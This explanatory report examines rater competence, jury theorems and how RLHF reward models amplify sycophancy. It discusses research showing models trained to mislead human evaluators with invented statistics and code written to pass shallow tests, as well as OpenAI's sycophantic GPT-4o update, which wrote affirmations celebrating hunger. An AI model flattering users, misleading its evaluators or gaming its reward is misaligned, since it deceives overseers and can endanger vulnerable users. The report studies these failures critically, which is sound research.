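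A reward model also has to score responses that nobody has rated, and it may learn a bias more easily than the knowledge that offsets it. Length is visible in every response, but correctness often depends on facts the reward model doesn't have. For example, raters with a pull of *t* = 1 towards the truth and *b* = 0.5 towards length choose a short, correct response over a long, wrong one 62 percent of the time. A reward model that learns all of *b* but only 40 percent of *t* scores the wrong response 0.1 higher. Something like this may have happened with the WebGPT comparisons, where people only slightly preferred longer answers but the reward model learned little else.

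### When training amplifies a lean

Shapira and colleagues work out what training does with such scores. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, and they sort the possible replies into those that agree with it (*A* = 1) and those that correct it (*A* = 0). The developer wants replies with high scores but does not want the model to drift too far from the model it started as, the *base model*. Training therefore maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away. A number *β* sets the strength of this optimisation, and a larger *β* means a weaker penalty. For a prompt *x* and a reply *y* with score *r*, the ideal solution is

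$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Here π is the probability that the model gives the reply, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. So training multiplies the probability of each reply by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales. Real training algorithms only approximate this.

Suppose the base model gives the Jupiter and Mercury responses equally often. The score difference of 0.24 multiplies the odds of Mercury by (0.56/0.44)^*β*. At *β* = 1, the trained model gives the Mercury response 56 percent of the time, as often as raters preferred it. This rises to 77 percent at *β* = 5, about 92 percent at *β* = 10, and about 99 percent at *β* = 20.

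The odds grow with *β* just as they grew with the vote margin in the margin rule. A *β* of 10 moves the model's behaviour as far as a ten-vote margin would move the beliefs of someone who thought each vote was right 56 percent of the time. Strong optimisation therefore brings back the near-certainty that was absent from the Bradley-Terry scores.

For the share of agreeing replies, the solution above gives an exact rule, which is Shapira and colleagues' first theorem:

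$$\Pr_\beta(A=1)-\Pr_{\text{base}}(A=1)=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{base}}\!\left(A,\,e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive when the agreeing replies that the base model writes tend to get larger weights $e^{\beta r}$ than its corrections do. Training makes the model more sycophantic on a prompt exactly when that holds. Since *A* is either 0 or 1, the covariance can be split into simpler parts. If *s* is the share of the base model's replies that agree, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting replies, the change equals

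$$\frac{s(1-s)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

The factor *s*(1 − *s*) is close to zero when the base model almost never agrees with the false belief. Shapira and colleagues point out that a base model confident in its own knowledge therefore shows hardly any amplification. Stronger optimisation weakens this protection. If the base model outputs "Mercury" 1 percent of the time, the trained model outputs it 1.3 percent of the time at *β* = 1, but 10 percent at *β* = 10.

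When optimisation is weak, $e^{\beta r}$ is approximately 1 + *βr*, so the change is about *β* · *s*(1 − *s*) · Δ. Here Δ is the *mean reward gap*, the average score of the agreeing replies minus the average score of the corrections. Sycophancy increases when Δ is positive and decreases when it is negative.

Strong optimisation can reverse that prediction because its effect depends on the highest-scoring replies of each kind rather than the average. In an example following a construction in the paper, every agreeing reply scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Corrections average only 0.5, so light training makes the model more sycophantic. Once *β* exceeds about 0.3, the rare excellent corrections outweigh everything else, and the model ends up less sycophantic than it began. If the rare high scores went to extremely pleasing falsehoods instead, strong optimisation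 would make the model more sycophantic.

A developer can also use a reward model without further training, through *best-of-N* selection, which means drawing *N* replies and showing the user the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove that this changes the share of agreeing replies by *N* times the covariance of *A* with $U^{N-1}$, where *U* is the fraction of the base model's replies that score no higher than a given reply. With *N* = 16, selection makes a reply at the 90th percentile about 3.3 times as likely as before and practically eliminates one at the median. As with training, the change in agreement depends on which replies score highest.

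### From comparisons to a reward gap

The mean reward gap has to come from the raters' choices. Only comparisons of an agreeing reply with a correcting one can show which kind raters prefer, and Shapira and colleagues call these *mixed pairs*. For each mixed pair, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply *y*₁ to the correction *y*₀, and then average over the pairs that the base model would produce. In the Bradley-Terry case, this *mixed-pair bias statistic* is

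$$B=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right]$$

Theorem 4 in the paper states that Δ is positive if and only if *B* is positive, provided the raters' preferences have the Bradley-Terry form. In the proof, a flexible enough reward model with unlimited data matches every preference probability exactly, so each score difference equals the log-odds for that pair. Averaging both sides over mixed pairs gives Δ = *B*. Since the theorem already assumes unlimited data, collecting more votes from the same population cannot remove the gap.

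*B* averages log-odds, which can give a different result from counting votes. For example, raters might compare one agreeing reply with each of ten corrections. They prefer the agreeing reply 60 percent of the time against nine of the corrections, but only 1 percent of the time against the tenth, which is exceptionally clear. The agreeing reply wins a majority in nine of the ten pairs and 54.1 percent of all votes. But its log-odds are 0.405 in each of those nine pairs and −4.595 in the tenth, for an average of about −0.095, so the reward favours correction.

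If the base model gave the agreeing reply half the time and each correction 5 percent of the time, training at *β* = 1 would cut agreement to about 9 percent and raise the tenth correction to 86 percent. More generally, Shapira and colleagues prove that agreeing replies can win any share of the votes below 100 percent and still have a negative gap.

The opposite case is more worrying. Suppose raters compare one correction with ten replies that agree with a false belief. They choose the correction 60 percent of the time against nine of the replies, but only 1 percent of the time against the tenth, which is unusually persuasive. The raters' average competence across these pairs is 54 percent, and a majority vote on each pair would go wrong on only one in ten. But the persuasive reply has by far the highest score, so the same training would make the model give it 86 percent of the time. Because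 training concentrates on the highest-scoring reply, a single badly misleading reply can lead a model to agree with a false belief even when raters are right more often than wrong across the pairs.

Real preferences may not have the Bradley-Terry form. Pooling is one reason, since a mixture of raters who each fit the formula need not fit it as a group. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four replies, two of each kind, in which raters' preferences run in a circle. *B* is 0.316, which points towards agreement, but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.066. They also bound how far such a misfit can go. If every relevant preference lies between *δ* and 1 − *δ*, and the reward model's probabilities are off by *ε* on average, then

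$$\Delta \ge B-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

If preferences lie between 10 and 90 percent and the average error is two percentage points, the correction term is 0.22. A consistent lean of 56 percent towards agreement would give a *B* of 0.24, which is just enough to guarantee a positive gap.

### Testing the prediction on open reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models favour agreement with a falsehood. They used factual questions where the user either suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies, using hidden instructions to produce each kind. They scored all 128 with three openly available reward models, the largest of which has 7 billion parameters.

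On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when users challenged an answer than when they suggested one. So these reward models gave corrections higher scores on most prompts, but optimisation should make things worse on a large minority.

To check that, Shapira and colleagues divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-*N* selection to a different language model. As *N* grew, the rate of sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative gap, which matches the theory.

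This is a fairly easy test to pass, because the reward model that measured the gap also picked the winning replies. It isn't circular, though, because the gap was measured on replies that another model had been instructed to write, and it might not have carried over. Shapira and colleagues also compared an openly published RLHF model with the same model before RLHF, and found the RLHF version more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. That result is consistent with the general explanation but doesn't link the increase to the particular gaps they had measured.

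The 30 to 40 percent figure deserves some caution. The hidden instructions may have changed the style of the replies as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for length or emotional tone. A reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone could therefore appear to reward agreement. In one of the example prompts, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so agreeing would not endorse a false belief. Companies also often use much larger reward models than these. Finally, no human raters took part, so the experiment tests only how scores affect behaviour, and the link from raters to scores rests on the theory.

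### When training makes raters worse

This report has so far treated competence as a fixed property of raters and items, but training changes the responses, and therefore the items that raters judge next. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge a model's outputs before and after RLHF. The models tested had 7 billion parameters each, date from 2023, and are now several generations old.

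In the question-answering task, a model read a question about a long story, picked one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the story. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. No evaluator saw the same question twice or knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

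Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model based on human judgments of arguments about such stories and once with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming they had too few human judgments, so they designed a reward that imitated how evaluators checked programs. Evaluators in a pilot had typically written two or three simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as one evaluator's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49). It is a clear example of a shared bias, because even a hundred evaluators will miss the same bugs if they all write simple tests.

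RLHF raised the share of outputs that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how many were correct.

| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before | After | False positive rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
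| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The overall error rate rose above one half only with the task-specific reward model, where evaluators' average accuracy fell from 57 to 42 percent. If every question in that setting had been as hard as the average one, a majority of 101 independent evaluators would have gone from being right about 92 percent of the time to about 4 percent. Questions differ in difficulty, so the real change would be less extreme, but the fall in accuracy is enough that pooling judgments would reduce accuracy on a typical question instead of improving it.

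The false positive rates changed more sharply. Wen and colleagues calculated them only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that the comparison covered the same questions. The share of these wrong answers that evaluators rejected fell from 59 to 35 percent with the task-specific reward model, from 53 to 30 percent with the general one, and from 70 to 52 percent in programming. With the general reward model, evaluators accepted most of these wrong answers, although their overall accuracy remained slightly better than chance.

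Evaluators stated their confidence on a five-step scale, and the researchers counted "unsure" as rejecting the model's output. An unsure evaluator was therefore scored as correct whenever the output was wrong, which makes the false positive rates conservative. In each set-up, the researchers chose 200 of the 250 questions from those the model got right both times or wrong both times, with equal numbers of each. Each false positive rate is therefore based on about 100 questions. With one judgment per question, its standard error is about five percentage points, well below the increases of 18 to 24 points. To estimate the overall error rates, the researchers reweighted the answers to reflect how often each kind of question occurred.

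In programming, the evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not simply trying less hard. Between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the model was trained, so the increase in errors didn't come from a few gullible people.

Their comments suggest that the model's arguments for wrong answers were often irrelevant or self-contradictory before training, and that afterwards they were consistent and used invented statistics or selected quotations. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and avoided the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of them but typically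 failed an evaluator's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained the models with rewards based on true correctness and tested evaluators on 160 of the questions. The models' accuracy improved, and the evaluators' false positive rate rose far less than it did with the imperfect rewards. This supports their explanation that the problem came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

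### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-ran part of the experiment from its published code and found that the software cut off each story after a few hundred tokens during training, although the stories averaged about 5,000. At their request, GPT-4o checked the shortened stories and judged that 86 to 88 percent lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models' input did not include the story at all.

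In the simple model of truth against a surface feature, this sets the reward model's *t* to zero. The reward model could detect whether an argument sounded convincing, but not whether it fitted the story. The language model could seldom find the right answer either, so it could mainly improve its persuasiveness. In the re-run, it gave the same letter, always A or always B, in about 98 percent of its answers.

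Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reward model with the full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52 to about 50 percent. When the answers can be found and the reward model can check them, a model may raise its score more easily by improving at the task than by becoming more persuasive.

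Their evidence has gaps too. They changed several things at once, and when they went back to the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the shortened stories explain most of the difference in accuracy, while the new language model or the reasoning step seems to have removed the original decline. They counted a model as exploiting the reward only if its accuracy fell, which would miss a model that stayed at chance but became more convincing. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they re-trained only one of the three set-ups.

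*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that popular training software often cuts off long texts, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates human judges who lack the time to check a long article. The second defence has some merit, since raters often judge claims they can't verify. But the evaluators in this experiment had the story and three minutes to search it, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for.

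Even if the critique is right, people judged the trained models' outputs less accurately, whatever had produced those outputs. But the critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, especially for the one result where evaluators' accuracy fell below one half, because the task-specific reward model also lacked the story. The critique affects the programming result less. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Evaluators' accuracy in that task fell a long way but stayed above one half.

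Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval gives models an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in a released product, through feedback from users rather than paid annotators.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. Users had complained that it flattered them constantly, and some of its replies were dangerous. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated going hungry, and ChatGPT wrote them.

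The earlier of OpenAI's two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), announced the withdrawal of the update and called it "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI said it trained its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It said that in this update it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI's later account, *Expanding on sycophancy*, explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the signals already in use. OpenAI defended using this data in general, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

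A modest change of this kind could matter because it could reverse the sign of the mean reward gap. When a developer adds two rewards, their gaps add in proportion to their weights. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary signal has a gap of −0.3, in favour of correction, and the users' votes have a gap of +0.5, in favour of agreement. With 70 percent of the weight on the primary signal and the rest on the votes, the combined gap is −0.06, and light training makes the model less sycophantic. With 60 percent on the primary signal, the combined gap is +0.02, and light training makes the model more sycophantic, even though neither signal has changed.

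How much the votes contributed is uncertain. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, among other things. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial by itself but "may have played a part" in combination. OpenAI also hedged its statement about the primary signal by opening it with "we believe in aggregate". Willison (2025) quotes those words on his blog, but Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* omits them, which makes the explanation sound more settled than it was.

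The episode is also weak evidence on whether the users who voted were wrong more often than right, because a thumbs-up rates one reply without comparing it with an alternative, and many of those replies had no checkable answer. But the users were rating replies to their own prompts, the arrangement that Shapira and colleagues expect to produce the most sycophancy. Some of the checks before release relied on the same kind of judgment. OpenAI tests promising updates on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, their choices between pairs of replies and how much they use the product. If users like being flattered, a flattering model will do well on all three. Futurism reports that OpenAI released the model even though expert testers had raised concerns about its behaviour.

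## Is average competence really below one half?

When researchers check raters against a standard of correctness, they usually find that the raters are right about 70 to 80 percent of the time. This is evidence against the claim that raters are generally wrong more often than right. But even with an average of 75 percent across items, raters could be wrong more often than right on a large minority of them, and we can learn little from the published figures about how large that minority is.

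### Why missed errors are not enough

A taste for long or agreeable responses takes competence below one half only where it outweighs the pull of the truth. A high false positive rate looks like stronger evidence, but it describes only what raters do with wrong responses. Suppose raters accept 90 percent of correct responses and 60 percent of wrong ones. If a share *w* of the sample is wrong, their overall accuracy is

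$$0.9\,(1-w) + 0.4\,w = 0.9 - 0.5\,w$$

The raters are right 80 percent of the time if a fifth of the responses are wrong, 65 percent if half are, and 50 percent if four fifths are, even though they behave identically in all three samples.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 192 people work through difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75 percent of them. Anyone who accepted every answer would have scored 75 percent without catching a single error. In some earlier experiments, the researchers told the model which side to argue, so that it was right exactly half the time and anyone who accepted every answer would have scored 50 percent.

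The mix matters less when raters compare two responses, because every item then contains one correct and one wrong response. Suppose a rater judges the two independently, picks the one they accept, and tosses a coin if they accept both or neither. If the rater accepts correct responses with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *f*, competence is

$$p = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(a - f)$$

With *a* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.6, a rater chooses the correct response from a pair 65 percent of the time. So raters who accept most wrong responses can still choose correctly between two more than half the time, as long as they accept correct responses even more often.

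These raters accept both responses or neither 58 percent of the time, and style could decide those cases instead of a coin flip. Competence would fall below one half if style decided more than 76 percent of them in favour of the wrong response. That threshold corresponds to a stylistic preference of about 1.15 on the log-odds scale, roughly three times the largest preference for length reported earlier.

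### Measurements against a standard

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) mainly tested whether web search and code execution help AI judges, but they also measured how accurately people judge. They had GPT-4o mini write two answers of several sentences to each of 100 factual prompts, then planted one to three false names, numbers or dates in one answer from each pair. Three non-experts compared the answers. When they expressed a preference, they chose the more accurate answer 77 percent of the time. They called a tie in 18 percent of all judgments. If those ties were settled by coin flips, overall accuracy would be about 72 percent.

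Findeis and colleagues tried to leave the style unchanged when they planted the errors, so this result comes close to measuring the pull of the truth alone. An accuracy of 77 percent corresponds to *t* = 1.2. If raters also had a length preference of 0.39 and the wrong answer were always longer, accuracy would fall only to 69 percent. This calculation treats all the pairs as equally hard, though, and a wrong date is probably much harder to notice in some answers than in others.

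The largest measurement comes from Google DeepMind. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 crowd workers whether sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate. The workers could search the web and averaged about two and a half minutes per sentence. Across 1,918 sentences, individual ratings matched the reference label 75.1 percent of the time.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) used human raters to check an automatic score for correctness. Eight people from a university each compared 12 pairs of answers to ambiguous questions, knowing what the user had meant. They called 39 of the 96 comparisons ties. In the other 57, they preferred the answer with the higher score 41 times, or 72 percent (95 percent interval 59 to 82 percent). Splitting the ties evenly would give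 63 percent.

The standard here was GPT-4o-mini, a language model that compared each answer with a reference answer. If it ranked 85 percent of the pairs correctly, and its mistakes were unrelated to the raters', the raters' true competence would be about 81 percent. But it was instructed to reward depth and detail, which raters may also like. If the raters shared its mistakes, they would look more competent than they are.

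Votes on public sites are usually compared with experts' opinions. Visitors to Chatbot Arena write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and choose one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper about the site, graduate students re-judged a sample of these comparisons, spending three to five minutes on each and checking facts with a search engine. Visitors agreed with the students 73 to 83 percent of the time, while the students agreed with each other 79 to 90 percent of the time. The paper attributes most of the gap to visitors' mistakes and overlooked factual errors. *VisionArena* (2024) found similar agreement for questions about images, though its experts simply gave their preferences.

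Surge AI, a company that sells annotation, reported much worse results. It examined 500 votes from the site and disagreed with 52 percent of them. In one example, a voter chose an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular pan has nearly twice the area.

Surge AI doesn't explain how it chose or judged the votes, and it has a commercial interest in showing that unpaid voters are unreliable. Its 52 percent disagreement rate may also count ties. When ties count as a separate verdict, VisionArena's users disagreed with experts 44 percent of the time, and the experts disagreed with each other 41 percent of the time. If Surge AI counted ties this way, 52 percent would be a poor result for the voters, but it wouldn't mean that they chose the wrong answer more often than the right one.

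The table compares these results with two from earlier sections and with an easy test from *RSI Arena*, where one of the two answers was off topic.

| Study | Task | Raters | Time allowed | Sources | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RSI Arena* | Reject an off-topic answer | Conference and online voters | Voter's choice | Voter's choice | 98% and 96% correct in two stages |
| Findeis and colleagues | Choose between two factual answers, one with planted errors | 3 non-experts | Unspecified | Unspecified | 77% correct, without ties |
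| Jain and colleagues | Judge whether a sentence is accurate | 475 crowd workers | About 2.4 minutes on average | Web | 75% correct |
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | Choose the better of two answers | 8 university members | Unspecified | Explanation of what the user meant | 72% match with an AI score, without ties |
| *Chatbot Arena* | Choose the better of two answers | Site visitors | Voter's choice | Voter's choice | 73–83% agreement with fact-checking students |
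| *VisionArena* | Choose the better of two answers about an image | Site visitors | Voter's choice | Voter's choice | 72% agreement with PhD students, without ties |
| Kabir and colleagues | Choose between a human and a ChatGPT answer on programming | 12 programmers | 20 minutes | Web, documentation, running the code | About 57% correct (estimate) |
| Wen and colleagues, after RLHF | Judge an answer about a long story | 35 evaluators | 3 minutes | The story | 42% or 52% correct, depending on the reward |
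| Surge AI | Choose the better of two answers | Site visitors | Voter's choice | Voter's choice | 48% agreement with the company |

### Are raters wrong more often than right in general?

If average competence were below one half, most of these figures would be below 50 percent, but only two are. One is Surge AI's, and the other comes from the disputed experiment in which the reward model was not given the story.

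Mistakes shared by raters and experts can't explain agreement rates as high as these. Suppose the graduate students were right about 90 percent of the comparisons, and visitors shared every one of their mistakes. Visitors who agreed with them 73 percent of the time would have been right 63 percent of the time. For visitors to be wrong more often than right, the students would have had to be wrong on more than a fifth of the comparisons, despite checking the facts.

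Still, the agreement on Chatbot Arena is less impressive than it looks. Every comparison in that check was between GPT-4 Turbo and a much weaker model, and the students preferred GPT-4 Turbo 83 to 89 percent of the time. Someone who always chose GPT-4 Turbo would have agreed with each student 6 to 17 percentage points more often than the visitors did.

The published rates imply that, excluding ties, visitors agreed with the student in 10 to 82 percent of the cases where the student preferred the weaker model's answer, depending on the student and the weaker model. Each percentage is based on fewer than thirty comparisons, which is too few to be conclusive. But they show how raters can average near 75 percent and still do very poorly on the minority of items where the usual winner is wrong.

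### Are they wrong on particular kinds of item?

Individual raters in the study by Jain and colleagues were right 75 percent of the time on average. With an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, the majority verdict was right 80.6 percent of the time. If every sentence had been equally hard, five independent raters with a competence of 0.75 would have reached about 90 percent. The actual gain from pooling was only about a third of what Condorcet's formula predicts.

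So the sentences must have differed a lot in difficulty, unless errors in the reference labels explain the shortfall. But the two averages don't show whether any sentences were misleading. Suppose raters were always right on 38 percent of the sentences and had a competence of 0.6 on the rest. Then one rater would be right 75 percent of the time and a majority of five would be right 80 percent of the time, close to what Jain and colleagues found. No sentence would be misleading, and a large enough panel would be right about all of them.

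Suppose instead that competence was 0.875 on 78 percent of the sentences and 0.3 on the other 22 percent. One rater would again be right 75 percent of the time and a majority of five 80 percent, but a very large panel would be wrong about more than a fifth of the sentences. The second group might be false sentences that most people accept, since raters who tend to believe what they read do well on true sentences and badly on false ones.

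AI judges provide the clearest example of a kind of item on which accuracy falls below one half. Findeis and colleagues took 310 problems from programming competitions, each with a correct solution from the original dataset and a faulty one by GPT-4. Without tools, the AI judges preferred the correct solution only 26 to 42 percent of the time. On an easier set of programming problems, a simple judge based on GPT-4o was right more than 97 percent of the time. A judge can therefore be very accurate on easy items and worse than chance on hard ones in the same field. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the judges favored code resembling their own. Both the judges and the code are from older models, and human programmers may not share that preference.

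Human raters' average competence may be below one half on three kinds of items discussed in earlier sections: factual errors in otherwise attractive answers, invalid claims about the user's own conduct, and arguments by models that training has made more persuasive. In all three, the truth is hard to see and the wrong response has some other appeal. The table has no human figures for such items alone.

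Difficulty alone doesn't seem to push average competence below one half. Jain and colleagues looked separately at the 280 sentences on which their AI fact-checker was least confident. The human majority was right on 71 percent of these, compared with about 82 percent of the others, while the AI was right on only 60.5 percent of the 280. These sentences were therefore harder for people too, but on average they didn't mislead them.

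The subject of the question also matters. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed on 71 percent of pairs overall, and the published reliability scores correspond to about 75 percent agreement for law and regulation and 67 percent for the arts. Agreement is weak evidence of competence, but these figures show that expert preferences are a poor answer key in some subjects.

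The measurements therefore suggest that raters' average competence falls below one half only on some kinds of item, rather than in general. It is less certain whether a developer could recognise those items in advance. Raters seem to do worse when an AI judge has low confidence or the subject is difficult, but neither sign has been shown to identify items that most raters get wrong.

### Do the samples flatter raters or make them look worse?

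Many researchers choose hard cases on purpose. Sharma and colleagues picked the most convincing of thousands of false replies, Recchia and colleagues chose questions they expected non-experts to find hard, and Wen and colleagues focused on questions that a model got either right both before and after training or wrong both times. Raters would probably do better on a random sample of ordinary requests.

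But other choices make raters look more competent. Dropping ties removes comparisons where raters saw no difference, and raters would have guessed on some of these if forced to choose. Pairing a strong model with a weak one makes errors easier to spot, whereas the two responses in an RLHF comparison often come from the same model. Sites also shift towards more closely matched models as they collect votes. RSI Arena, for example, began sending more of its comparisons to models with similar ratings partway through each stage. A planted error in a plain factual answer lacks the persuasive wording that training might add.

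A better model can lower raters' average competence across items even if the raters and questions stay the same. Suppose a model produces 100 pairs, each with one correct and one wrong response. Raters have a competence of 0.9 on 80 easy pairs and 0.4 on 20 hard ones, for an average of 0.8. A better model gets most of the easy questions right every time, so those questions no longer produce a wrong response to compare. If only five easy pairs remain alongside the 20 hard ones, the average falls to 0.5. Raters make fewer mistakes in total, but a larger share of the verdicts used to train the model is wrong.

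Raters may also lose some of the knowledge advantage that let them catch errors. Recchia and colleagues re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. They found that this was probably partly because people knew answers that the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. In one of their own experiments, people who did online research became more confident in the model's answers even when they were wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that true claims had the clearest advantage over false ones when the persuader was a human rather than a language model.

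Figures from 2023 to 2025 may therefore overstate how well raters judge current models' remaining errors. The size of any overstatement is unknown, because current models also give correct explanations more often, which helps raters recognise the truth.

### What data would decide

The most useful data would be the share of raters who choose the correct response on each item. A hundred independent votes would usually distinguish an item with a competence of 0.4 from one at 0.5, but distinguishing 0.45 from 0.5 would take about 400.

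This need not require more ratings than existing studies. Jain and colleagues used roughly 10,500 ratings, spread over 1,918 sentences. The same number would give 100 ratings each for 105 items. If a fifth of all items were misleading, a random sample of 105 would estimate their share with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, plus some error from items on which average competence is close to one half. Jain and colleagues had a different aim, for which many sentences with a few ratings each made more sense.

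Researchers should randomly sample the response pairs that a developer uses for training, keeping only those with a checkable answer. They should make raters choose even when undecided, and record separately whether the wrong response is longer, more confident or closer to the user's belief. Repeating the measurement after each round of training would show whether the remaining errors are becoming harder for raters to spot.

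The working conditions in a study of rater competence should also match those of the developer's raters. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people reviewed suggested emissions figures from company reports. They accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct any they rejected. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonus payments made no consistent difference. Even a careful study could report higher competence than the developer's own raters achieve if its raters are unusually sceptical or its interface makes disagreement easy.

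If the items below one half shared a visible feature, such as a long wrong answer to a question few raters can check, a developer could treat those verdicts differently. Otherwise, the developer would know roughly how many majority verdicts were wrong but not which ones.

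## Does shared bias defeat the case for pooling many raters?

Someone who thinks that shared bias undermines pooling can argue as follows.

1. Developers who use ratings as evidence pool them because they expect a pooled verdict to be correct more often than one person's.
2. A large panel of independent raters meets that expectation on an item only if average competence on the item is above one half.
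3. Shared bias takes average competence below one half on some items.
4. On those items, a large panel is therefore less likely to be right than a single rater.

The last step is the reversal described earlier, in which the best jury has one member when voters are more often wrong than right, according to MathWorld. The argument is valid, but its conclusion applies only to items that raters more often get wrong than right. To show that developers should stop pooling, a critic must also show that these items matter more than the others and that some alternative would do better.

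### From Condorcet to Caplan

Condorcet himself distrusted large assemblies. In *Des mathématiques pour améliorer la démocratie*, Peyre (2017) quotes his warning that a very large assembly cannot consist of very enlightened people, and that its members will probably combine much ignorance with many prejudices. Condorcet concluded that pure democracy would suit only a people far less prejudiced than any known in history.

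Condorcet warned about common prejudices, which are shared biases, but also about less knowledgeable people joining as an assembly grows. A developer who starts with ten specialists and then hires a thousand crowd workers has this second problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adding less knowledgeable members can lower a majority's accuracy towards one half even if every newcomer is right more often than wrong.

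The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described the danger of adding voters without improving their competence. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, first published in 1814, he considers an assembly that is likely to err because it knows little about the subject, because the question is delicate, or because the truth contradicts established prejudices. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, he writes, the majority will probably be wrong, and this becomes more likely as the assembly grows. He recommends giving assemblies questions that most people can answer, and spreading information widely.

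The economist Bryan Caplan revived the objection in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). He argued that an informed minority can lead a mostly ignorant electorate to a good choice only if the ignorant voters' errors are random and so cancel out. To test this, he compared the American public's answers in a 1996 survey with professional economists' answers to the same questions. The public was more suspicious of markets and foreign trade, even after he adjusted for differences such as income and ideology. He interpreted the remaining gap as systematic error by the public.

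Caplan's answer key is open to question, since economists may share biases from their training. And even if the public's errors are systematic, the majority isn't necessarily wrong. In the planets example, where a fifth of the raters knew the answer, Jupiter won as long as no more than five in eight of the others leaned towards Mercury. But the fewer people know the answer, the less bias it takes to make the majority wrong. If only one rater in a hundred knows it, it is enough for about 50.5 percent of the rest to lean the wrong way.

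### What defenders of democracy reply

Epistemic democrats hold that democratic decisions deserve some trust because they tend to be correct. Those who rely on jury theorems can appeal to Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem, described earlier, in which large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann make a similar argument in their book *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018).

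On this view, a group's error is not a serious failure if misleading facts caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that a group "cannot beat the facts" and that matching them should count as a success. This is a reasonable defence of economists who misjudged the banks in 2007, since most sensible people with the same figures would have made the same mistake.

It is a weaker defence of raters. In the theorem, the "facts" include every influence that raters share, even how much time they are given. A rater who prefers the Mercury response because it has an explanation has not made the best possible use of misleading evidence. Anyone who looked up the length of a day on Jupiter would have chosen correctly, and the developer could have given raters time to look it up.

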